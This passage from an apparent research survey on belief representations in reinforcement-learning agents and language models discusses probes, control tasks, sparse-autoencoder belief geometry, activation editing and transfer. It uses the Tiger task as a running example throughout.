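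In the Tiger task, histories can take the place of words. After three listens there are eight possible sequences of sounds, and the experimenter gives each one a random label of 0 or 1. A probe flexible enough to learn any rule can get 90% of these labels right on average from a memory that stores only k, because the three sequences that lead to k = 1 look identical. It can get all of them right from the halving memory, which gives every sequence its own number. The probe can also read which side is ahead from either memory with perfect accuracy, so its selectivity is 10 points for the first memory and zero for the second. The difference comes from the extra information in the halving memory, not from the probe.

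*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a real case of this kind. Its probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain the information needed to predict random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer, and proposes a different baseline. The choice may matter little in practice, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found that the two criteria largely agreed on part-of-speech tagging in three languages.

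Selectivity also can't show that training produced the information, because a probe can succeed on an untrained network too, as Kuo and colleagues found. The experimenter therefore needs to score the same probe on the network before training. Even if a probe can read a belief from an untrained network, that belief may not be good enough to act on. In *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference*, an agent must decide whether to act or wait, and it performed near-optimally only when its recurrent connections were trained.

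### Looking for beliefs in Gemma-2-9B

These controls assume that the experimenter knows the correct posterior. For a language model trained on ordinary text, nobody knows what the hidden states are. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) therefore looked for the shape that beliefs would have. A belief over three hidden states consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Earlier studies had found such shapes in small transformers trained on sequences with known hidden states.

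Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. From 16,384 features in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the method picked out 13 groups whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron. On a small transformer with five known hidden processes, the same method had recovered all five and explained an average of 61% of the variation in the beliefs about them.

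A triangle can also appear without any belief, when several features each respond to a different kind of context and together cover a triangular region. Levinson calls this a tiling artifact. If the model represents a mixture of possibilities, position in the triangle should predict the model's next word better than the single most informative feature does, whereas the two should predict equally well if the triangle is a tiling artifact. Levinson compared the two predictors for the 50 words whose probabilities varied most, using separate samples from near the corners and from the interior.

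Five of the 13 groups passed the prediction test on at least one kind of sample, and two passed on both. For comparison, Levinson built random groups of features and kept the three that passed the same geometric screening. None of these passed the prediction test. One caption in the paper refers to a random group that passed, but the results listed under it include none. In the clearest case, a group of 26 features, the position explained 61% of the variation near the corners, compared with 54% for the best single feature.

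Three random groups are too few for a firm comparison. Since 5 of the 16 groups passed, all three random groups would fail 29% of the time even if they were as likely to pass as the others. A position in the triangle may also beat any single feature on the test because it combines many features, even if it doesn't represent a belief. Levinson raises this possibility for the group of 26.

Levinson also pushed the model's activity towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the text changed accordingly. The best group scored 0.419, but the random groups scored up to 0.358. The best group seems to track grammatical person and was the only one that both passed the prediction test and responded to steering. Even in that group, the position predicted better than the best feature only near the corners. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and says confirming it would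 require text with known hidden states.

### Changing the memory and watching the action

Steering tests whether the network uses the information, which no probe can do. If a network records the flashes but gives them no weight in its decisions, as in the small model of reward training, changing the stored count has no effect on its actions.

For a variable that the agent does use, we can predict from the ideal policy what each change should do. Suppose a Tiger agent is at k = 2 and c = 0, and the experimenter moves its memory along the direction that the probe reads.

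| Change to the memory | What the agent should do if it uses the count correctly |
|---|---|
| k from 2 to 3 | open the right-hand door now |
| k from 2 to 1 | listen now, and open after two more sounds from the left instead of one |
| k from 2 to −3 | open the left-hand door now |
| c from 0 to 2 | behave exactly as before |

The agent's next action should not change after two of these edits, and it need not change after any edit whose decision-weighted score is zero. The experimenter should therefore let the episode continue after each edit. A random change of the same size serves as a control, since any large enough disturbance can alter what a network does. The edited memory should also resemble one the agent produces in normal play.

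In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) ran a precise version of this test on transformers trained to predict the behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other. A linear probe explained at least 99.2% of the variation in the ideal observer's belief about each agent. Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the stored belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence, leaving the other unchanged, and compared the network's next prediction with what Bayes' rule gives for the edited pair. The edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching the unedited network's accuracy. Partial edits gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the network computes its predictions from the belief. Such edits worked poorly for some other processes. The result shows that a decoded belief can drive a network's output, but because these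 networks were trained only to predict, it does not show that reward training produces such a belief.

Two studies changed the activity of recurrent networks and measured the effect on their decisions. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* used a task in which the better of two choices switches without notice, and found a direction in the network's activity that tracked the probability of a switch. The researchers pushed the activity along this direction, against it, and, as a control, in a random direction. Perturbing the decoded activity biased the network's choices. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added directions found by probes to the memory of an agent that pushes boxes around a grid. The agent then formed and carried out the worse plan that the edit specified. This second experiment changed the agent's plan, not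 its belief about a hidden state.

### Why an edit that does nothing proves little

An edit can fail to change an agent's behavior even though the agent relies on the variable. Suppose a Tiger agent stores k twice and opens a door only when both copies have reached 3. At k = 2, changing only one copy to 3 has no effect, because the other is still 2. An experimenter who edited them one at a time would wrongly conclude that the agent used neither. More simply, an agent might store two copies and read only one. If the probe finds the unread copy, editing it does nothing.

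To look for a second copy, the experimenter can remove the decoded direction from the recorded memories and train a new probe on what remains. If the new probe can still decode k, the next edit should change both copies together. The experimenter can also replace the whole memory with one from a history with the same flashes but different sounds. If the agent then acts as it should after that history, the count must be somewhere in its memory. If it doesn't, the agent may be getting the count from elsewhere, as a Transformer can by rereading its input.

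*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a null result of this kind. In the study, the language model gpt-oss-20b moved through a grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, writing out its reasoning before each move. A probe could estimate how decided the model was from the model's activity over up to 12 of the last tokens (pieces of text) in its reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a particular move to this activity produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the activity over the whole window of tokens with activity from another decision redirected at most 20.8% of moves.

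Changing the written reasoning had a far larger effect. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that went with that reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-best move always switched the model's preference when its confidence was below 0.7, and did so in 62.5% of cases when its confidence was at least 0.95. One plausible explanation is that the earlier text still contained the decision, so the model could recover it after an edit to the last few tokens. Okcu and colleagues warn that the failed edits don't show that the information was unused. The edited activity encoded decisiveness rather than a belief about the grid, and the model could see the whole grid at every step.

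The same study measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the belief decoded from the model's activity. This belief-action gap fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, even though the probe's accuracy at identifying the agent's exact cell dropped from 34.8% to 13.1%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had to infer what the model valued from its own moves. After reasoning, the inferred values predicted only 45% of new moves, with four possible moves each time.

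### Agents that state a belief and act against it

Researchers can check an agent's belief without a probe if the agent writes it down. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), Sin, Feng and colleagues had three vision-language models gather evidence and decide when to answer. Before each action, the model listed the answers it still considered possible. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. After lifting cups 1 and 3 without finding it, the model should write that cups 2 and 4 remain possible, then lift one of them.

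The tests covered three sets of tasks:

- **HiddenGames:** seven tasks, including the cups and Minesweeper, with 756 test games. The models trained on other games of the same tasks.
- **Pro-Worlds:** 15 visual puzzles that the model sees through a small movable window, with at most 35 moves before it must answer.
- **RoboQuest:** ten household tasks for a simulated robot.

In the first two sets, the simulator could calculate the exact posterior after every step. Sin and colleagues counted the evidence as sufficient when the most probable answer had a posterior probability of at least 0.95. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so they checked whether the model had met all the task's evidence requirements.

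The untrained models often ignored their own written lists of possible answers. When the evidence was insufficient and the list contained several answers, they still answered in 3% to 68% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks. Sin and colleagues then trained the models with a reward for each action, based on what a planner with the exact posterior would do. For example, with two cups left, lifting either one scored 0 and naming a cup scored −7.42, even if the guess was right. The reward did not depend on the written list. After training, the models answered in only 0.1% to 2.2% of such cases.

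Training raised the share of correct answers but did not consistently make the lists more accurate. The table compares each model before and after training, and the model wrote a list in both cases. A list is exact if it contains every answer that the evidence still allows and no others.

| Model and tasks | Exact lists | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, HiddenGames | 47.8% → 60.3% | 38.1% → 48.5% |
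| Qwen3-VL-4B, HiddenGames | 46.8% → 41.0% | 24.5% → 36.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HiddenGames | 48.4% → 45.5% | 23.9% → 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Pro-Worlds | 82.4% → 75.0% | 23.9% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Pro-Worlds | 77.1% → 69.3% | 18.2% → 28.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Pro-Worlds | 75.7% → 70.8% | 20.5% → 29.9% |

The one clear improvement in the lists came mainly from having fewer unreadable ones. The trained models did better because they waited for more evidence before answering. In 51% of HiddenGames episodes, they had enough evidence when they answered, compared with 8% for the same models before training and without a list. With the same amount of evidence, their answers were no more accurate.

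Rewarding the list itself did not help. In a matched pair of runs with Qwen3-VL-4B on HiddenGames, adding this reward raised the share of exact lists from 39% to 57%, but correct answers rose only from 35.3% to 35.9%. When the reward scored only the list, the model did no better than before training.

Sin and colleagues conclude that training taught the models to act on their beliefs. But they found only that the models' lists and actions agree more often after training, which is weaker evidence because nobody edited the lists to test whether the actions would change. The model also received its full record of actions and observations at every turn, so it could have used that record to produce the list and the decision to wait separately. A direct test would replace "cups 2 and 4" with "cup 4" in the list and check whether the model answers too early. Okcu and colleagues did something similar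 when they inserted sentences into a model's reasoning.

Answering early is not always a mistake. In Minesweeper, the trained models often kept taking steps that revealed nothing and never gave an answer. Largely for this reason, 19% of their HiddenGames episodes ended without an answer, up from 7% before training. A list of possible answers works only when observations can rule answers out completely. In the Tiger task, sounds never completely rule out either door, so an exact list would still include both at k = 3, when the agent should stop listening.

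## What happens to a partial belief when the task changes?

A partial belief is sufficient only for a particular reward function, particular dynamics and the histories the agent encounters. If any of these changes, a previously harmless gap in memory can reduce the agent's reward. The lasting damage depends on whether the memory lacks the information the agent now needs or contains it but no output layer uses it.

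### Changing the Tiger task

Suppose a Tiger agent stores only the seven counts from −3 to 3 and opens a door at a lead of three. Once its count reaches 3 or −3, more sounds from the favoured side don't change it.

Suppose the reward for winning the coin bet described earlier rises from 1 to 10. Because the agent has forgotten the flashes, it wins half its bets instead of about 95%. It therefore earns at least 4.5 less per episode than if it had remembered them, which is almost as much as the 5.16 the original task was worth.

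**Dynamics.** Let q be the accuracy of each sound, and let p be the posterior for the favoured side at a lead of n. An agent that opens at that lead earns on average

110p − 100 − n(2p − 1) / (2q − 1)

where the last term is the average number of sounds it listens to. If the accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.95, the best lead is two, which earns 7.49, and an agent that still waits for three earns 6.65. If the accuracy falls to 0.7, the best lead is four. That earns −2.94, compared with −4.43 for opening at three.

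If the tiger starts to move, the lead is no longer enough. Suppose the accuracy is 0.85 and the tiger changes sides with probability 0.1 before each sound. The sequences left, left, right and right, left, left both give k = 1, but the posterior for "left" is 0.52 after the first and 0.89 after the second, because recent sounds count for more. The halving memory described earlier distinguishes the two sequences (−0.25 and 1.25), so its extra information about the order of the sounds becomes useful.

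Suppose an experimenter locks the doors for the first five sounds, and the agent hears four from the left and then one from the right. The true lead is three, so the agent should open the right-hand door. It listens instead, because its count stopped at 3 and then fell to 2, and it loses 0.82. If the doors stay locked for twelve sounds, six from the left followed by six from the right, the evidence cancels out but the count ends at −3. The agent then opens a door with even odds of being right, for an expected value of −45, when listening would be worth 5.16. Neither fault can appear in normal play, because the agent always opens a door at a lead of three.

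### Information that is lost and information that is unused

A new output layer can use only the information that the memory still contains. An experimenter can therefore freeze the weights that update the memory, train only a new output layer on the changed task, and compare its reward with the best achievable reward. The table shows what this comparison would give for the seven-count agent if the new layer picked one fixed action for each count.

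| Change | What the agent now needs | Is it in the seven counts? | Remaining regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for guessing the coin | count of flashes | no | at least 4.5 |
| Accuracy rises to 0.95 | counts from −2 to 2 | yes | 0 |
| Accuracy falls to 0.7 | counts from −4 to 4 | no | 1.50 |
| Tiger moves | order of the sounds | no | positive |
| Doors stay locked | counts beyond 3 | no | depends on the sounds |

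Two agents that behave identically on the original task can differ in this test. In the small model of reward training, one network ended up recording the flashes without using them, and another stopped recording them. With a new output layer, the first could start winning coin bets at once, while the second would first have to learn to remember the flashes. Finding unused information about the coin with a probe helps predict how easily the agent can adapt, but not how much reward it earns now.

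A new output layer that is too simple can miss stored information, just as a probe can.

### Memory after unfamiliar histories

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether their networks' memories still tracked the posterior after histories that the learned policy would not normally produce. They let the trained GRU networks act, but with probability ε replaced each action with a random one, for six values of ε from 0 to 1. They estimated the mutual information between memory and posterior as before.

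This information increased during training at every noise level, but it was lower when there was more noise. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that the memory generalises reasonably well. They suggest this is because estimating Q usually requires a richer summary of the history than choosing the best action does, and because the networks trained on varied histories as the agent explored.

The exploration rate in training was 0.2, so the noisy test histories were not entirely new. In the 50-step maze, a typical walk to the junction would have included about ten exploratory actions. The same exploration would partly protect a Tiger agent. Exploratory actions are chosen at random from three options, so the agent would listen at a lead of three about 7% of the time. This would give it some practice with leads of four, though leads of six would still be very rare.

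The lower information at high noise is harder to interpret. The memory may track the posterior less accurately after unfamiliar histories, or the posterior may vary less, leaving less information to store. The second explanation is weak in the maze, because the random actions favour moving right and still take the agent along most of the corridor. It is more plausible on the mountain, where an agent that moves at random makes slow progress and may form a narrower range of beliefs. The test measured only what the memory contained, not whether the network chose good actions after these histories.

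### Do better beliefs transfer better?

Kuo and colleagues compared how their reward-trained and predictive agents performed when the task changed. In the first experiment, they trained both on the moving-tiger task with 70% accurate sounds and tested them at 80% without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.94 ± 3.82, which was close to optimal, and the reward-trained agent's was −25.56 ± 1.80. If these uncertainties are standard errors, as in the paper's other figures, the gap is about 2.3 times its standard error.

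Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that better representations generalise better. But the reward-trained agent had already fallen short of the optimal return at 70%, so it may have carried a poor policy over to the new task. Comparing agents that performed equally well before the change would measure transfer separately.

The predictive agent's recurrent layer was not clearly better either. On the 70% task, the state error when reconstructing the posterior from the recurrent layer was 0.0003 for the reward-trained agent and 0.0008 for the predictive one. The predictive agent's advantage was again in its bottleneck, which was easier to reconstruct from the posterior (0.023 against 0.071). Since both recurrent layers contained the posterior, if representation explains the difference in return, it is probably because the predictive agent's policy used a bottleneck that was more closely determined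 by the posterior.

Even an exact belief for the old task would be wrong in the new one, because each sound is now stronger evidence than the agent learned to expect. The error need not reduce reward much. In the basic Tiger task, where the tiger stays put, the best policy for 70% accuracy waits until one side leads by four sounds. At 80% accuracy, that policy earns 2.96, while the best policy, which waits for a lead of three, earns 3.46. An agent could therefore transfer well from 70% to 80% without adjusting its belief. Kuo and colleagues did not report the change from 80% to 70%, where an agent that had learned to open a door on a smaller lead would open the tiger's door more often.

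The second experiment used the oracle bandit, in which one lever reveals the number of the best lever. Both agents first trained on episodes where the best lever was one of levers 1 to 5, then on episodes where it was one of levers 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new task significantly faster. Again the comparison is uneven, because the reward-trained agent had not learned to use the oracle consistently in the full version of the task. The predictive agent might also learn levers 6 to 10 faster than the reward-trained agent with no earlier training. Training fresh copies of both agents on those levers would show how much of the advantage came from transfer.

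Neither experiment froze the memory and trained a new output layer, so neither can show whether the reward-trained agent lacked the information it needed or failed to use it.

### Which part of predictive training matters?

The two agents differ in more than whether they make predictions. The predictive agent's bottleneck represents a probability distribution, and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty discourages this distribution from changing much at each step. The penalty is meant to make the updates resemble Bayesian ones. In this agent, reward trains only the policy network, and prediction trains the recurrent layer.

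Kuo and colleagues tested both features by removing the penalty in one version and letting reward also train the recurrent layer in another. The table shows the state error from bottleneck to posterior, multiplied by 100.

| Task | Full predictive agent | Without the KL penalty | With reward also training the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 1.77 | 4.21 | 1.16 |
| Dynamic bandit, identical levers | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
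| Dynamic Tiger, accuracy 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.08 | 24.4 | 0.23 |
| Latent goal cart | 0.24 | 1.75 | 0.30 |

Letting reward train the memory made little difference overall. It reduced the error in the two-armed bandit and increased it slightly in the other tasks. Kuo and colleagues conclude that predictive learning is largely responsible for the better representations.

The middle column makes that conclusion less secure. Without the penalty, the error rose in every task. In the oracle bandit, prediction alone was not enough to produce a usable posterior in the bottleneck, although the recurrent layer still had one (0.14). Kuo and colleagues did not test a reward-trained agent with the penalty but no predictions, which would show how much the penalty can do by itself. The ablations measured only how closely the agents resembled the ideal observer. The transfer tests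 were not repeated on the modified agents, so the results do not show which feature improved transfer.

### Why prediction keeps more of the posterior

Theory still gives good reason to expect a predictive memory to contain more. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from hidden Markov models, which move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. These models had three symbols and three hidden states, so each posterior is a point in a triangle. When the researchers plotted the networks' final activity along its main directions of variation, the points closely matched the intricate pattern that exact posteriors form in the triangle.

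In one of their models, each hidden state emits its preferred symbol with probability 0.48 and each of the others with probability 0.26. If b₁ is the posterior for the first state, then

Pr(first symbol next) = 0.26 + 0.22 b₁

The same holds for the other two states. Anyone who knows the correct probabilities of the next symbol can solve these equations for the whole posterior. A network that predicts perfectly must therefore distinguish any two different posteriors, so it cannot discard any part of the posterior. If the network were rewarded only for naming the most probable state, its output would need to distinguish just three cases.

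Piotrowski and colleagues claim more generally, based on earlier work by Shai and colleagues, that a transformer trained on next-symbol prediction must represent the probabilities of the entire future. But a transformer can reread its input, so in principle it could work out what each later prediction requires only when making it. Their experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because the next symbol's probabilities in those experiments already determine the posterior, and therefore the probabilities of the entire future.

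The networks reached the posterior in two stages. The attention layer, which combines information from earlier positions, added a separate correction for each earlier symbol, with older symbols counting for less. This only approximates Bayes' rule, which accounts for how the symbols combine. The next layer then brought the result close to the correct posterior. A probe on the first stage would therefore find a distorted belief even if the network's final layer contained a good one.

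The coin in the Tiger task fits the same kind of equation. If b is the posterior for heads, then

Pr(gold next) = 0.15 + 0.70 b

A network that predicts the flashes perfectly must therefore keep information about the coin, as condition P2b requires. Piotrowski and colleagues did not train any network on reward or add a nuisance variable, so this argument, not an experiment, supports extending their result to the coin.

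A predictive memory needs to keep a variable only if that variable helps forecast later observations. If the lamp flashed gold or silver at random each time, past flashes would not help predict future ones, so the memory could forget them. No later observation depends on the card that multiplies rewards, so the memory could forget the card too, unless it also had to predict rewards.

Training a network to predict the next sound also does little to prepare it for the locked doors. The next sound agrees with the majority with probability 0.846 at a lead of three and 0.849 at a lead of four. A network that treats the two leads as the same loses less than 0.0001 bits of accuracy on that prediction, so training only weakly favors separating them. The difference between the leads affects prediction more after a few contrary sounds, but such histories are rare.

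A predictive memory does help when the rewards change. If the task starts rewarding guesses about the coin, an agent that has learned to predict the flashes needs only a new output layer. However, this agent uses part of its memory for information that may never increase its reward.

### How many numbers does a family of goals require?

A designer who knows which goals an agent may receive can require it to keep less than the full posterior. Meng and colleagues work this out for the object-moving task described earlier. The difference in expected cost between the two actions is κ − 2 g · d, so three numbers (κ, d₁ and d₂) determine it for every goal point g in the plane.

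For example, suppose action x always moves the object to (2, 0), while action y moves it to (0, 1) or (0, −1) with equal probability. The mean end points are (2, 0) and (0, 0), so d is (2, 0). The mean squared distances from the origin are 4 and 1, so κ is 3. The cost of x minus the cost of y is then

3 − 4g₁

where g₁ is the goal's horizontal coordinate. Action x is better when g₁ is above 0.75, whatever the vertical coordinate. For a goal at (0.9, 0), x costs 1.21 and y costs 1.81. An agent that compared only the mean end points would choose y, because it would ignore the spread in y's outcomes.

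The result assumes two actions and a squared-distance cost. It also assumes that, given the hidden state, the history provides no further information about where an action will lead, and that the goal provides no information about the hidden state.

The number of statistics depends on the goals. Meng and colleagues show that the relevant dimension is one plus the dimension of the smallest point, line or plane that contains all of them:

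| Possible goals | Numbers to keep |
|---|---|
| a single point | 1 |
| several points on one line | 2 |
| points that do not all lie on one line | 3 |

For example, if every goal lies on the horizontal axis, g₂ is always zero and the agent can forget d₂. With three non-collinear goals, the agent needs all three numbers, and it needs no others if more goals are added in the plane.

These sizes are minimums only for summaries that give the exact cost difference as a weighted sum, with weights set by the goal. The proof also requires histories varied enough for all three statistics to matter.

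An agent trained on a narrow set of goals may fail when new goals are added. If all the training goals are on the horizontal axis, an error in d₂ never affects a decision, so training gives the agent no reason to correct it. The error can start to affect decisions with the first goal off the axis. Meng and colleagues therefore give no guarantee for unseen goals.

Their experiments also show that a summary can be sufficient in theory and still be hard to learn. They trained networks on partly masked radar images, with nine goals and two actions. A network that estimated the three statistics had an average regret of 0.0306, compared with 0.0450 for a baseline that treated every image alike. Predicting the nine cost differences directly did slightly better, with a regret of 0.0286. On eight new goals, the network with all three statistics had lower regret than one that used only mean end points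 when the mask moved right (0.056 against 0.062), but higher regret when it moved left (0.085 against 0.065).

The Tiger task has a similar progression. If the rewards behind the doors can vary freely, an agent about to make one final decision needs the exact posterior for the tiger's side, because any two values call for different choices under some rewards. If it may also have to bet on the coin at varying odds, it needs the posterior for heads too. A bet on a combination, such as the tiger on the left and the coin showing heads, requires the probability of that combination. If the tiger and the coin are independent, the agent can calculate this by multiplying the two probabilities it already has. Otherwise it may need a third probability, and the three together determine the posterior over all four joint states.

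A rich enough set of goals requires the full posterior in any task. Suppose the agent may have to choose, as in Nayebi's test, between betting on a hidden state s and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If two posteriors give s different probabilities, some lottery has a chance of winning that falls between them. The agent should bet on s under the posterior that makes s more likely and enter the lottery under the other. An agent that may face this choice for any state and any lottery can't treat any two different posteriors as the same without risking a loss.
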